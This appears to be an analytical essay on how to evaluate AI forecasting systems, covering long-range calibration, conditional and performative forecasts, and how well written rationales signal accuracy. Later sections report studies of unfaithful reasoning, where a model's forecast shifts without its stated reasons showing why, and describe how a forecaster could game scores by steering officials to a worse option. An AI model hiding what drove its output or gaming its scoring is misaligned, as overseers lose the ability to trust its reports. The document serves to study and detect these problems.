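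Evidence from human forecasters gives little reason to assume that skill on short-term questions carries over to long-term ones. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 book on expert predictions, in which specialists barely beat chance. Superforecasters later did much better, but mostly on shorter-term questions. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, argued that superforecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions.

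The best attempt to connect short-range accuracy with long-range forecasts is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, some reaching to 2100. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament*, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their views on long-term risks, and all the correlations were close to zero. A user therefore cannot settle a long-range disagreement by siding with the people who did best on short questions. Short-range skill may still be useful over long horizons, but nobody knows yet who was right about 2100.

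Individual participants also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all participants did much better than individuals, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change formula, but it did not beat the trend formula. Many things barely change over several years, so a forecaster can look farsighted by predicting no change. A vendor that reports good long-range results should therefore report how both formulas did on the same questions.

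Simulations avoid the wait for real outcomes. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a free strategy game modeled on *Civilization*, in which civilizations build cities, develop technologies and fight wars. A model reads a report on a game at turn 60 and forecasts its state at seven later dates, 30 turns apart. The program then runs the game forward and scores the forecasts. The models read the reports almost perfectly, so misreading can't explain poor forecasts.

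For nine general-purpose models, including GPT-5.1, the average Brier score on yes-or-no questions rose from 0.205 at turn 90 to 0.287 at turn 210, and was 0.264 at turn 270. At the two longer horizons, the models would have scored better by answering 50% to every question. Forecasts of quantities, such as how many cities a civilization would have, got steadily worse, and by the end the average error score was 4.8 times as high as at the start. In a companion analysis, a model forecast the amount of gold that a treasury had only a 10% chance of falling below. At the two longest horizons, treasuries fell below that amount about half the time.

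That result is a warning about overconfidence at long range, but it doesn't measure how well specialized AI forecasters predict world events. The yes-or-no questions came from only 11 game worlds, with simplified rules and computer-controlled players that follow fixed scripts. Across 30 models, rankings in the game correlated at 0.43 with rankings on ForecastBench's dataset questions, so the two tests partly measure the same thing.

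### Telling 1% from 3%

Forecasts of rare events are hard to check even when they resolve quickly. Suppose a safeguard against an accident costs 2% of the damage the accident would do. It is worth buying if the chance of an accident is 3%, but not if it is 1%. The user therefore wants to know whether events that the forecaster puts at 1% happen 1% of the time.

A reasonable test for 300 independent forecasts of 1% is to raise the alarm if seven or more of the events happen. If the true rate is 1%, the expected number is three, and the test gives a false alarm about 3% of the time. If the true rate is 3%, the expected number is nine, and the test catches the error about 80% of the time. So it takes roughly 300 resolved questions of the same kind to tell a true 1% from a true 3%. Fifty are far too few, because even at a true rate of 3% there is a 22% chance that none of the events happens and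 the forecaster's record looks perfect.

Leaderboards are worse than a simple count of outcomes for checking forecasts of rare events. When the true chance is 3%, a forecaster who says 1% scores only 0.0004 Brier points worse per question, on average, than one who says 3%. The score difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.0068, so confirming which forecaster is better would take around 2,300 questions. Caps on extreme forecasts add another problem, because a system that never goes below 3%, as FutureSearch's manual describes, gives the same forecast for a 1-in-33 risk and a 1-in-10,000 risk.

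A user who needs this kind of precision can sometimes split the rare event into more common steps. A bank failure, for example, may require a large loss, a run on deposits and a refusal by the government to step in. Each step happens often enough to test, but the forecaster's skill at combining them needs its own test. Simulation is another option. Lee and colleagues can generate as many disasters as they like, but only within the game.

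### Questions that begin with "if"

A conditional question asks for the chance of one event if another happens, such as the chance of a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election. The companies FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic sell such forecasts. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions around late 2025 and found that it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The models seemed not to fully understand what a condition was.

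Alexander's account contains no figures, and better models have come out since. The researchers he spoke to expected gradual improvement, not a sudden fix. They thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions but would not guess whether it was ahead of an average smart person. The institute is working on a new benchmark, with results due in a few months. Until then, a vendor's record on ordinary questions is weak support for its conditional forecasts.

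Vendors can't easily build a separate record for conditional forecasts, because nobody can score one unless its condition comes true. If conditions come true 10% of the time, a tester has to ask 7,840 questions to score 784, the number needed in the earlier example to detect a gap of 0.01 Brier points. The original ForecastBench partly solved this by pairing two events in half of its 1,000 questions and asking for the probability of every combination. Dividing the probability of both events by the probability of one gives the conditional probability of the other, and every pair resolves. But the superforecasters' time was too expensive for them to answer any of the pairs, so there is no expert human standard for comparison.

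### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal one

People who ask "if" questions usually want to know what an action would cause, and even a perfect conditional forecast may not tell them. In an example from FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, a researcher at the company asked Claude Opus 5 for the chance of an AI disaster costing more than $1 billion, with and without a US legislative pause on training the most advanced AI. The model gave 62% with a pause and 8% without. It had put the chance of a pause at only 1.5%, and its reasoning was that such a law would pass only after some great shock. The same shock would probably have caused the damage, so the gap between the two forecasts doesn't show that a pause would make a disaster more likely.

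An invented set of numbers shows that this reasoning can produce the whole gap. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a shock. After a shock, a pause passes 20% of the time and a disaster occurs 90% of the time. Without one, the figures are 0.5% and 4.5%. The pause itself has no effect at all on disasters. Then the chance of a pause is 1.5%, and

P(disaster | pause) = (0.05 × 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.005 × 0.045) / 0.01475 ≈ 62%.

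The same calculation for worlds without a pause gives 8%. This example reproduces the model's three numbers, even though the pause has no effect in it. If someone could simply impose or block a pause, the chance of a disaster would be 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.045, or about 8.8%, in either case. If the pause instead cut the risk by a third in every case, the forecast conditional on a pause would still be 42%, about five times the forecast without one.

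One remedy is to make the forecast conditional on more variables. If the user asks separately about worlds with a shock and worlds without one, the misleading gap disappears. Alexander points out that an AI forecaster could do this for ten yes-or-no variables at once, giving 1,024 combinations, far too many to ask of people. At least one company tries something similar, but there are no studies of how well it works. The user also has to choose the right variables, because leaving out a common cause keeps the false effect, and holding fixed something that the action changes can hide a real effect.

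FutureSearch's remedy is a prompt instructing the forecaster to imagine advising the person who is about to decide, and to forecast the outcome separately under each option, including how other people would react. The company says this works when one specific person is deciding, that person supplies the context, and the decision is soon and hard to reverse. A grantmaker choosing between $0, $100 and $1,000 fits these conditions well, but a vote in Congress does not, and the company did not fix its own example about the pause. As evidence that the method works, the company says the resulting reasoning looks like a good human adviser's. It also points out that the method uses a validated forecaster, but that forecaster earned its record on questions that weren't causal.

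A real test needs a world where someone can change one thing and see what follows. History happens only once, so FOCUS, an earlier program at IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, had hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations. The strategy game Freeciv serves the same purpose for AI. Lee and colleagues copy a saved game, change one thing, and let the altered copy continue. In one trial they switched a civilization's government to a republic, and in another they added 500 gold to its treasury. Because the experimenter makes the change, no hidden shock can have caused both the change and what follows.

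All nine models had a positive average "intervention gain" in both trials, ranging from 0.013 to 0.062. As a control, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 a condition that changed nothing, and its Brier score hardly moved (0.165 against 0.169). With the real change of government, the score rose to 0.360. They conclude that the model was responding to the change and not just to the word "if". But 0.360 is a bad score, so it isn't evidence that the response was accurate. The researchers describe these trials as demonstrations. They also suggest replaying each altered game many times with different random numbers to show how often an outcome follows from a change, not just whether it followed once.

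### Forecasts of AI progress

AI progress is a domain where forecasters with strong general records have mostly erred in the same direction. In the 2022 tournament, these were the average probabilities that each group gave to what AI went on to achieve:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
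| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' numbers would imply a 1-in-32,000 chance of all four results if the results were independent, but they weren't, because a general speed-up in AI would raise all four. Even for perfectly linked events, the chance that all of them happen can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, so a forecaster who believed these numbers should have given the combination at most 2.3%. The participants were not too cautious about technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and the superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured from the air was 32 times the actual amount.

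In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Almost everyone was far off on mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve something like a Millennium Problem (one of seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize) was about 2054. In summer 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI superforecasters gave a 5% chance that it would happen that year. It happened in September, with a result on the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow. Quanta Magazine reported that the proof passed the proof checker Lean.

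Some experts told Alexander that none of this shows a problem, because even good forecasters will miss sometimes. Events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, and people remember those better than the unlikely events that didn't happen. For example, 73 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 1% chance when they answered clearthis and Caracoa's *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* before July 2025, and it didn't happen. The errors also haven't all been in one direction. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast progress, overestimated the pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, put actual progress on its numerical measures at 65% of the predicted pace, and later at about 75%. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not have large effects on GDP and employment by now.

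The reply is a good answer to any single miss. Suppose a user thinks it equally likely that forecasters are well calibrated on AI and that events they put at 5% happen 25% of the time. One such event raises the odds of bias to five to one, which is noticeable but not conclusive. The reply is a weaker answer to the tournament results, because the tournament fixed its questions in 2022, although the institute's summary highlights only four AI results out of 38 resolved questions. The most likely explanation is that forecasters made the same mistake on many questions. Todd thinks his own forecasts were too slow partly because he doubted that the faster trend since 2024 would last. He says he had corrected this by the end of 2025, and other forecasters may have done the same, but the 5% forecast came later.

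The exact wording of the question matters here too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes a similar question, whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Problem by 2027. Dan Mayland gave 2%, largely because the institute that awards the prize waits at least two years after publication. A proof from September 2026 can't meet that rule before September 2028, so his forecast will probably score well even though AI has solved the problem. Alexander does not give the wording of the question behind the 5%.

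"AI" is also too broad to be one domain. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviewed *What 2026 Looks Like*, Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 set of predictions. The technical predictions, such as chatbots turning into agents, held up, but most of the political and cultural ones, such as a big surge in AI propaganda, did not. The treaty question is a political one. The evidence that forecasters underestimate what AI can do is a reason to distrust a low probability for a technical milestone, but not to think 1% is too low for a treaty.

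### Forecasts that change the outcome

Forecasting contests rely on the assumption that a forecast doesn't affect what it predicts. That is reasonable for a swimmer's world record, but less so for a bank run, an election or a famine, especially if many people trust the same few systems. Harford quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz's observation that the only way to be sure where someone will be tomorrow is to make them be there. Researchers call forecasts that influence their own outcomes performative predictions.

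Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of a run if the published forecast is below 50%, and a 98% chance otherwise, because the forecast frightens depositors. Forecasts of 10% and 98% would then both be accurate. Even an accurate forecast has an average Brier penalty of *f*(1 − *f*), where *f* is the true chance after publication. The forecaster can't control that penalty for an ordinary event, but here it depends on which forecast is published. It is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the 10% forecast and 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196 for the 98% forecast. The 98% forecast scores better because publishing it makes the outcome more predictable, by causing 88 extra runs in every hundred cases.

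A warning can prevent the event it predicts. Suppose health officials act whenever the forecast chance of an outbreak is 30% or higher, and acting cuts the actual chance from 60% to 5%. No forecast can then match the probability that results from it. If the forecaster says 60%, officials act and the expected Brier score is 0.35, where lower is better and a 50% forecast would score 0.25. A forecast of 30%, just high enough to make officials act, scores 0.11. The 60% forecast is the most informative for officials because it gives the risk if they do nothing, but it scores much worse.

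AI forecasters that train only on questions that resolved before training began cannot learn this trick, because nobody acted on their training forecasts. The danger arises if a developer trains a system on its published forecasts, or keeps whichever version scores best on them.

One remedy is to score only forecasts that nobody acted on. A developer seals a random share of the forecasts until the questions resolve, and trains and ranks systems on those alone. For a sealed forecast the chance of a bank run stays at 10%, so an alarm of 98% scores 0.86, worse than the 0.09 for an honest 10%. But nobody can use the sealed forecasts. If the developer seals one in five, it needs 3,920 forecasts to get 784 that count, and it has to withhold some warnings on urgent questions. Sealing only the questions that nobody cares about would reduce this loss, but the record would then not cover the important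 ones. The score also measures only how well the system predicts what happens when nobody has read the forecast.

Another remedy is to ask for a forecast under each possible action, such as the chance of an outbreak with and without a vaccination campaign. Officials can then respond without making the forecast wrong. But only the forecast for the action they choose gets a score, which creates a new way to cheat. Suppose program A has a 50% chance of success and program B a 5% chance, and officials choose whichever has the higher forecast. Honest forecasts lead them to choose A, giving an expected score of 0.25, where lower is better. Forecasts of 0% for A and 5% for B lead them to choose B, giving an expected score of 0.0475. The forecaster gets a better score for steering officials to the worse program, and no outcome exposes its false forecast about A.

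Officials can prevent this by sometimes choosing at random and giving more weight to the scores of programs they rarely choose. If they choose the program with the lower forecast one time in ten, they multiply its score by ten when they choose it and divide the other program's score by 0.9 the rest of the time. On average, both forecasts then count fully whichever program looks better, and lying about A worsens the forecaster's average score by 0.25. The random choice also removes hidden common causes from the comparison, so the forecasts become causal. But scores with a tenfold weight are very noisy, and one time in ten the officials have to run the program they expect to fail.

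## What the written reasons reveal about accuracy

When few past forecasts resemble the current question, a user may have little besides the written rationale to judge a forecast by. The rationale could be informative even if it did not produce the forecast, provided that better-looking reasons tend to accompany more accurate forecasts. There is a slight link of this kind among human forecasters. The evidence for AI forecasters is thinner, and there are grounds to expect a weaker link.

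### Sixty markers of good reasoning

The main evidence comes from ACE, a geopolitical forecasting tournament that IARPA sponsored from 2011 to 2015. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) analyzed 55,463 forecasts with written rationales on 368 yes-or-no questions. They kept each person's first rationale on a question if it had at least ten words. Half of the rationales had 35 words or fewer.

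The researchers described sixty reasoning patterns, such as deriving a base rate, ignoring contrary evidence or oversimplifying. GPT-4o read each rationale with its question and forecast, and scored every pattern 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present). The researchers then used a regression to combine the scores into one quality score, which they tested on data they had not used to fit the regression.

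They measured a forecast's accuracy by comparing its Brier score with that of the crowd (the median of the eleven forecasts before it). This removes much of the difference between easy and hard questions. They measured a forecaster's accuracy by averaging a similar measure over a season of at least ten questions.

The quality score correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and at 0.51 with the accuracy of forecasters. (Zero means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.) Older methods, which mostly count kinds of words, correlated at 0.06 and 0.39. The correlations are higher for forecasters largely because luck averages out over a season.

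The score was better at identifying weak forecasts than excellent ones. When the researchers sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by quality score, the lowest group trailed the crowd by 0.13 Brier points and the third-lowest by only 0.04. Accuracy rose by 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three. A poor rationale is therefore a warning sign, but an excellent rationale is little better than an ordinary one as evidence of accuracy. The largest differences among forecasters were also at the bottom, although accuracy kept rising further up.

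GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023, so it could have included the outcomes of the tournament's questions, and GPT-4o could have given lower scores to the reasoning behind wrong answers. To test for this leakage, Karvetski and colleagues applied the same scoring to a newer experiment, whose questions resolved in summer 2025. The correlations were 0.16 for forecasts and 0.46 for forecasters, so leakage probably explains little of the original result.

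### What a correlation of 0.19 is worth

A correlation of 0.19 means that the quality score accounts for 0.19², or 3.6%, of the variation in accuracy. If both measures follow bell curves, a forecast with a better-than-median rationale has a chance of

1/2 + arcsin(0.19)/π ≈ 56%

of being more accurate than the median forecast, compared with 50% for a forecast picked at random. That is too small a shift to justify changing a single probability.

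Rationale quality becomes a useful signal over hundreds of forecasts. If an analyst has 300 forecasts and keeps the 150 with the better rationales, about 84 of those will be more accurate than the median, compared with 75 if the analyst had picked at random. Dropping only the forecasts with the worst rationales makes better use of the signal. In the tournament, removing the lowest ninth would have improved the average Brier score, relative to the crowd, by about 0.01, which is as large as the lead that took 784 questions to confirm in the earlier example.

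The gain shrinks if the analyst then combines the forecasts. Karvetski and colleagues took thirty forecasts on each question and kept the ten or twenty with the best rationales. This barely improved the median, which most outliers hardly affect anyway. Choosing the forecasters with the best rationales over a whole season worked better.

A forecaster's track record is still a better guide to future accuracy than the quality score. Accuracy in the next season had a correlation of 0.70 with accuracy in the previous season and 0.55 with the quality score. A user choosing between two AI systems with long records should compare those records. The figures for forecasters describe differences between people, so they don't help someone who is reading several rationales from one system.

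### Human readers reward length

In the tournament's last season, other forecasters rated some of the rationales for usefulness on a five-point scale. Across the 5,190 rationales with at least three ratings, the average rating correlated at only 0.07 with forecast accuracy. The quality score correlated at 0.23 with accuracy on the same rationales.

Much of the raters' trouble came from favoring longer explanations. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with the square root of the word count, which had a correlation of −0.03 with accuracy. They also gave too much weight to facts, although facts did go with accuracy. They gave almost no weight to extreme confidence, such as flat statements that something "will" happen, even though it was the strongest sign of inaccuracy once the regression took the other patterns into account. The raters also often disagreed with one another, with an average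 correlation of 0.33 between two raters.

However, the comparison was not quite even, because the raters saw only the text, while GPT-4o also saw the probability. The pattern with the most weight in the quality score was whether the forecast matched the rationale, which the raters could not judge without seeing the forecast. Some of the gap between 0.07 and 0.23 probably comes from this extra information.

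Human readers did better in the newer experiment, where they rated how helpful each rationale was for revising their own forecasts. Over 42,809 rationales, their ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.19, slightly above the quality score's 0.16. The quality score was still better at identifying good forecasters (0.46 against 0.33 for the ratings), and readers still favored longer rationales. People therefore have some ability to judge reasons, but how well they do it depends on the task. A reader who knows about the bias toward length can try to correct for it.

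### When good-looking reasons are cheap

People wrote all of those rationales, and looking up a base rate takes them effort. Someone who makes that effort may also be careful in ways that don't show in the text. A language model can easily include base rates, caveats and citations in every rationale, and if it does, their presence can't help a reader tell good forecasts from bad ones. Developers also commonly train language models on human ratings of their answers. If those raters favor length, as the tournament's raters did, the models will learn to write longer answers.

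Even among people, training can improve the markers in written reasons without a matching gain in accuracy. The tournament randomly assigned some forecasters to training in probability, and Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 newcomers who received it with 199 who did not. The trained group scored higher on statistical reasoning and use of facts, but its accuracy was practically the same. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit to accuracy.

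When AI models got web access for their World Cup forecasts in *LLM-SoccerArena*, their rationales also changed a great deal, but their accuracy improved only slightly. The share of rationales that mentioned recent form rose by 68 percentage points, betting odds by 60, and injuries or lineups by 53. The Brier score improved from 0.535 to 0.512, compared with 0.667 for giving each of the three outcomes the same chance. GPT-5.5 had the richest evidence and the largest improvement, while Qwen 3.7 Max added less evidence and barely improved, so the rationales may tell readers something about accuracy. But this compares only two models, and the published results don't link the evidence in individual rationales to the accuracy of the forecasts.

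Facts in an AI rationale may also be false. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, describe Prophet Arena, a benchmark that collects a short rationale with each forecast but bases its main scores only on the probabilities. In a separate test, they asked models to recall 100 events from before their knowledge cutoffs. Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash reported recognizing events in every category, but almost everything they recalled about weather and politics was wrong. GPT-5's recollections of economic and political events were all correct. A precise date or figure is therefore weaker evidence of care when a model supplies it from memory.

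A fluent explanation can hide a bad forecast. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, explain a statistical program's forecasts of one household's electricity use. Other runs of the same models then acted as judges in five tasks, such as estimating the size of the forecast's error. The explanations did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy on any task.

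In one experiment, the judges' average confidence rose from 3.81 to 3.95 out of 5 when they saw an explanation. An explanation written for a different week raised it to 3.90, although that rise narrowly missed statistical significance. In another experiment, the researchers fed the program corrupted data. The judges recognized 30% of the resulting forecasts as unreliable when they saw no explanation, but only 15% when they saw one, because the explanations described the corrupted data as if it made sense.

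These judges were language models, and the explanations described another program's forecasts of electricity use, so the numbers may not hold for people reading about world events. But the same kind of failure could easily occur there. If an AI forecaster's search returns a bad source, the forecaster may turn it into a smooth argument in its rationale.

Users can test whether rationale quality predicts accuracy for a particular AI forecaster. A different language model scores the rationales for its resolved forecasts without seeing the outcomes, and users check whether forecasts with low-scoring rationales tended to do worse than a benchmark such as the market price. The questions should have resolved after the scoring model's training ended, so that it didn't learn the outcomes in training. Detecting a correlation of 0.19 requires about 215 independent forecasts, and detecting one of 0.07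 requires about 1,600. Scoring 215 rationales would cost about $1.50 at the 0.7 cents each that Karvetski and colleagues paid for GPT-4o.

The scoring model should also receive all the patterns in a single request. When the researchers asked GPT-4o about one pattern at a time, it reported a clear mismatch between forecast and rationale in 497 of 500 cases. This did not happen when it scored all sixty patterns together.

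### A reading checklist

A reader with one rationale and no scoring model can make five checks:

1. Does the number match the argument? Cover the forecast, read the reasons, write down the probability they suggest, and then compare. Be suspicious of flat certainty.
2. Does the rationale state a base rate? Look for a count of similar past cases, not just a story about causes.
3. Does it address the resolution criteria, including the deadline?
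4. Do the sources hold up? Open the ones behind the claims that matter most, and then a random sample of the rest.
5. Does it say what would change the forecast?

The tournament supports some of these checks much better than others. For each check, the table gives the weight of the closest pattern in the quality score. The two columns of weights use different scales.

| Check | Closest pattern | Weight for forecasts | Weight for forecasters |
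|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Forecast and rationale match | 0.023 | 0.046 |
| Base rate | Statistical reasoning | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Criteria | Close reading of the criteria | 0 | 0.007 |
| Criteria | Attention to the time left | 0.001 | 0.032 |
| Sources | Judging a source's credibility | Too rare to test | Too rare to test |
| Change | Conditions for an update | 0 | 0 |

A check can be useful even if it has a low weight. Some patterns overlap, and the regression may give the weight to only one of them. For example, ignoring past cases had a weight of −0.027 for forecasters, but this pattern largely overlaps with the base rate one. A check can also expose a factual error or a badly worded question, even if it doesn't predict accuracy in general.

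The 7% forecast that US respiratory infections will halve by 2040 does reasonably well on the first check, because all four reasons point to a low probability. But the same reasons would also fit a forecast of 1%, so the check can detect only large mismatches between the reasons and the number.

On the second, the rationale cites fifty years of failed vaccine work but gives no rate. Laplace's rule of succession, a common rule of thumb, puts the chance of at least one success in the next 14 years at 14/(50 + 14 + 1), or about 22%. To reach 7%, the chance that a successful vaccine halves infections in time would have to be about one in three. That seems generous with more than 200 viruses to deal with, although the project also includes nasal sprays and air cleaning, which the history of vaccines doesn't cover. None of the four reasons includes a more relevant base rate, such as how often any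 common illness has halved within 14 years.

The rationale is strongest on the resolution criteria, where it points out that the US doesn't routinely count colds. The lack of a count also makes the 7% harder to interpret, since it could reflect a 14% chance that infections halve and a 50% chance that anyone could verify it. A donor would care more about the 14%, which is another reason to rewrite the question.

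Nobody will read all 212 sources, so it makes sense to start with those for the project's timetable and the missing count of colds, since two of the four reasons depend on them. Checking a random sample of the rest gives a rough idea of their quality. If 5% of the citations don't support their claims, a sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one bad citation, and a sample of 45 has a 90% chance.

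None of the four reasons includes a condition that would change the forecast, but the timetable provides a test. If the first products are five to seven years away, they should arrive between 2031 and 2033. A user can note those dates and rerun the question if a product arrives before 2031 or if 2033 passes without one.

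## Testing whether the stated reasons moved the forecast

If a forecast depends on a news article, removing the article should change the probability, and the stated reasons should change too if they are faithful. Someone who can rerun the AI forecaster without the article can check both. In the main study of this kind, a small forecasting model often changed its forecast without changing its reasons, although part of that result may be noise.

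### Changing one input

The test has four steps:

1. Save the articles that the forecaster found and give it the same ones in every run, with live search switched off. Otherwise it may find a removed fact on another site.
2. Run the unchanged question at least three times. The spread of the answers is the run-to-run noise.
3. Change one thing and run the question three more times. The change can be an ablation (removing every article that contains a certain fact), a planted article with false evidence, or a new detail in the question.
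4. Compare the average probabilities, then compare the reasons. Whoever compares the reasons should not know which runs had the change.

Users who can't control the search can still change the wording of the question, which needs only a text box.

The noise varies a great deal between systems. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), a language model made three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses, and about 96% of the variation was between responses, so repeated forecasts for the same response nearly agreed. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) ran a small forecaster twice with identical inputs, and the probabilities differed by an average of 6 percentage points, even though each was the median of five runs. Someone who removed an article from that system's inputs and ran it once more could easily mistake random variation for the article's effect.

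Adding or removing text can also move a forecast, whatever the text says. *The Corroboration Illusion* therefore added balanced articles to each question as a placebo, and counted only the effect of its misleading articles beyond the placebo's effect. An ablation needs a similar control, such as removing an article of similar length that has no bearing on the outcome.

Here is an invented test of the forecast that US respiratory infections will halve by 2040, with three runs per condition:

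| Change | Forecasts | Average | Forecast moved? | Reasons moved? | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 7, 9% | 7% | | | |
| Question now promises a yearly official count of colds | 11, 13, 15% | 13% | Yes | Yes; the missing count is gone | The missing count did hold the forecast down |
| No articles on failed vaccines | 6, 8, 10% | 8% | No | Yes; the vaccine history is gone | The history had little effect, or other evidence took its place |
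| No page giving another forecaster's 5% | 12, 14, 16% | 14% | Yes | No | Hidden influence |
| No article on nasal sprays | 4, 6, 8% | 6% | No | No | No sign that the article mattered |

The runs in each row have a standard deviation of 2 points. With three runs on each side, a difference must reach 4.5 points, or about 2.3 standard deviations, to be significant at the 5% level. The shifts of 6 and 7 points are significant, and the shifts of 1 point are not. A user who tests twenty articles this way should still expect about one false alarm.

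Hidden influence is the most worrying result. If the forecaster relied heavily on someone else's forecast of 5% to reach its own 7%, the agreement between them is not independent support, and a reader of the rationale would not know that.

When the stated reasons change but the forecast doesn't, the cause is harder to identify. The vaccine history may have had no effect on the forecast, or it may have been one of two good grounds for a low number, either of which was enough. Removing both grounds would distinguish these cases, because the forecast would then change only if the grounds mattered.

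Three runs per condition are too few to detect small effects. Detecting a true shift of 2 points would take about 16 runs per condition. At the $8 that Alexander paid for the colds forecast, comparing two conditions would then cost $256, compared with $120 for all fifteen runs in the table. Three runs per condition are also few for judging the reasons. If three of the six rationales from two conditions mention the missing count, all three would come from the expected condition by chance one time in twenty.

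The size of the shift after an ablation can also show whether a system weighs evidence as instructed. *AlphaBet* prompts its forecaster to move far from the base rate for strong, specific evidence and barely at all for weak evidence. A system given this instruction isn't following it if removing a vague opinion piece moves its forecast as much as removing an official report.

### What happened when researchers removed articles

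Sarfati and colleagues ran the test at scale in July 2026. Their forecaster, EF-8B, is a small model trained from the open model Qwen3-8B. It answers questions such as which court will hold a hearing and gives a probability that its answer is right. The prompt usually included five news articles for each question.

For 354 questions, the researchers removed one article at a time and ran each version three times. They also reran the original prompts three times as a control. This gave 1,303 pairs of forecasts and reasoning, with and without one article. They measured the change in the forecast as the difference between the average stated probabilities.

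To measure how much the reasoning changed, they scored the similarity between chains of thought by their words and character sequences. They first compared the control runs with one another to see how much the text varied by chance, then compared the control runs with the runs that lacked the article. They counted the reasoning as changed only if the second similarity was lower than the first.

Changes in the probability and changes in the reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.215, where 1 means that the pairs fall in the same order on both measures. The probability moved by more than 5 points in 460 pairs. In 107 of those (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it would by chance, so a reader of the chain of thought would have had no sign that the missing article mattered.

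But averages of three runs can easily differ by more than 5 points by chance. If the article had no effect and single runs had a standard deviation of 6.6 points, 35% of pairs would still pass that threshold, the same share as the observed 460 of 1,303. Sarfati and colleagues listed a comparison with ordinary sampling noise as one of their tests but reported no result for it. Some of the 107 silent cases are therefore probably noise, and the published figures don't show how many.

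The stated probability also measures only part of the forecast. It is the confidence in whichever answer the model chose, so if only probabilities are compared, a switch from one court at 60% to another at 60% would count as no change.

The study needs replication by people with less at stake. Its two lead authors work for Goodfire, which makes tools for inspecting models, and Eternis, which makes the forecaster. Goodfire's AI research agent ran the experiments with human feedback, and the researchers reviewed the results.

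### What happened when they planted false evidence

A second experiment added evidence instead of removing it. For each of 489 questions, Claude Sonnet wrote one misleading article, which the researchers inserted among the real ones. Claude Sonnet also judged whether the forecaster's chain of thought mentioned the article and how the forecaster interpreted it.

On 81.2% of questions, the forecaster adopted the article's false evidence and cited it. On 14.7%, it mentioned the article but resisted it. Twelve questions (2.5%) were silent cases, in which the forecast followed the article but none of the three chains of thought mentioned it. Among individual runs that followed the article, 3.8% did not mention it.

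The written reasoning was faithful, since it accurately showed that the model had treated a fabricated article as true. But the model accepted almost anything plausible, which is a bad result for forecasting. If the test had measured only disclosure, the forecaster would have looked trustworthy. An overseer could catch the error by reading the reasoning and opening the cited source.

The 2.5% and the 23% are not comparable, because one is a share of all questions and the other is a share of pairs with a large shift. The planting test also gave credit for any mention of the article, while the ablation test compared whole texts. Even so, the model may disclose misleading evidence more readily than ordinary evidence. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a similar difference that Cornish and Rogers found in the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. On 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of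 harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Users should run both tests, because a forecaster that behaved this way would pass a test with fake articles and still leave out the real ones that moved its forecast.

### Answers given before any reasoning

In the test that made the model answer before reasoning, Sarfati and colleagues gave a larger version, EF-32B, the question and the articles, followed by an empty reasoning section. They ran each question ten times this way and ten times normally.

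The forced answer matched the model's most common reasoned answer on 67% of questions in the main test set, and on 64% and 56% in two other sets. The model's confidence hardly depended on reasoning either. On the main set, its confidence with and without reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.90. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the forced answer was wrong, the model corrected it after reasoning 4% of the time and gave the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

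The 67% may be an underestimate of how much was settled in advance, because reasoned runs also disagree with one another. Even at the least random setting, single runs of the smaller EF-8B gave that model's most common answer at most 66% of the time. Many of the mismatches could therefore be due to ordinary randomness rather than the reasoning.

Larger models also settle on answers early, but only for some questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B on multiple-choice questions. They cut off the reasoning at different points and tried to predict the final answer in three ways: by forcing the model to answer, by reading its activations with a probe, and by having another language model read the text so far. If the probe can predict the answer long before the reading model can, some of the text in between presents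 the answer as undecided when the model has already settled on it.

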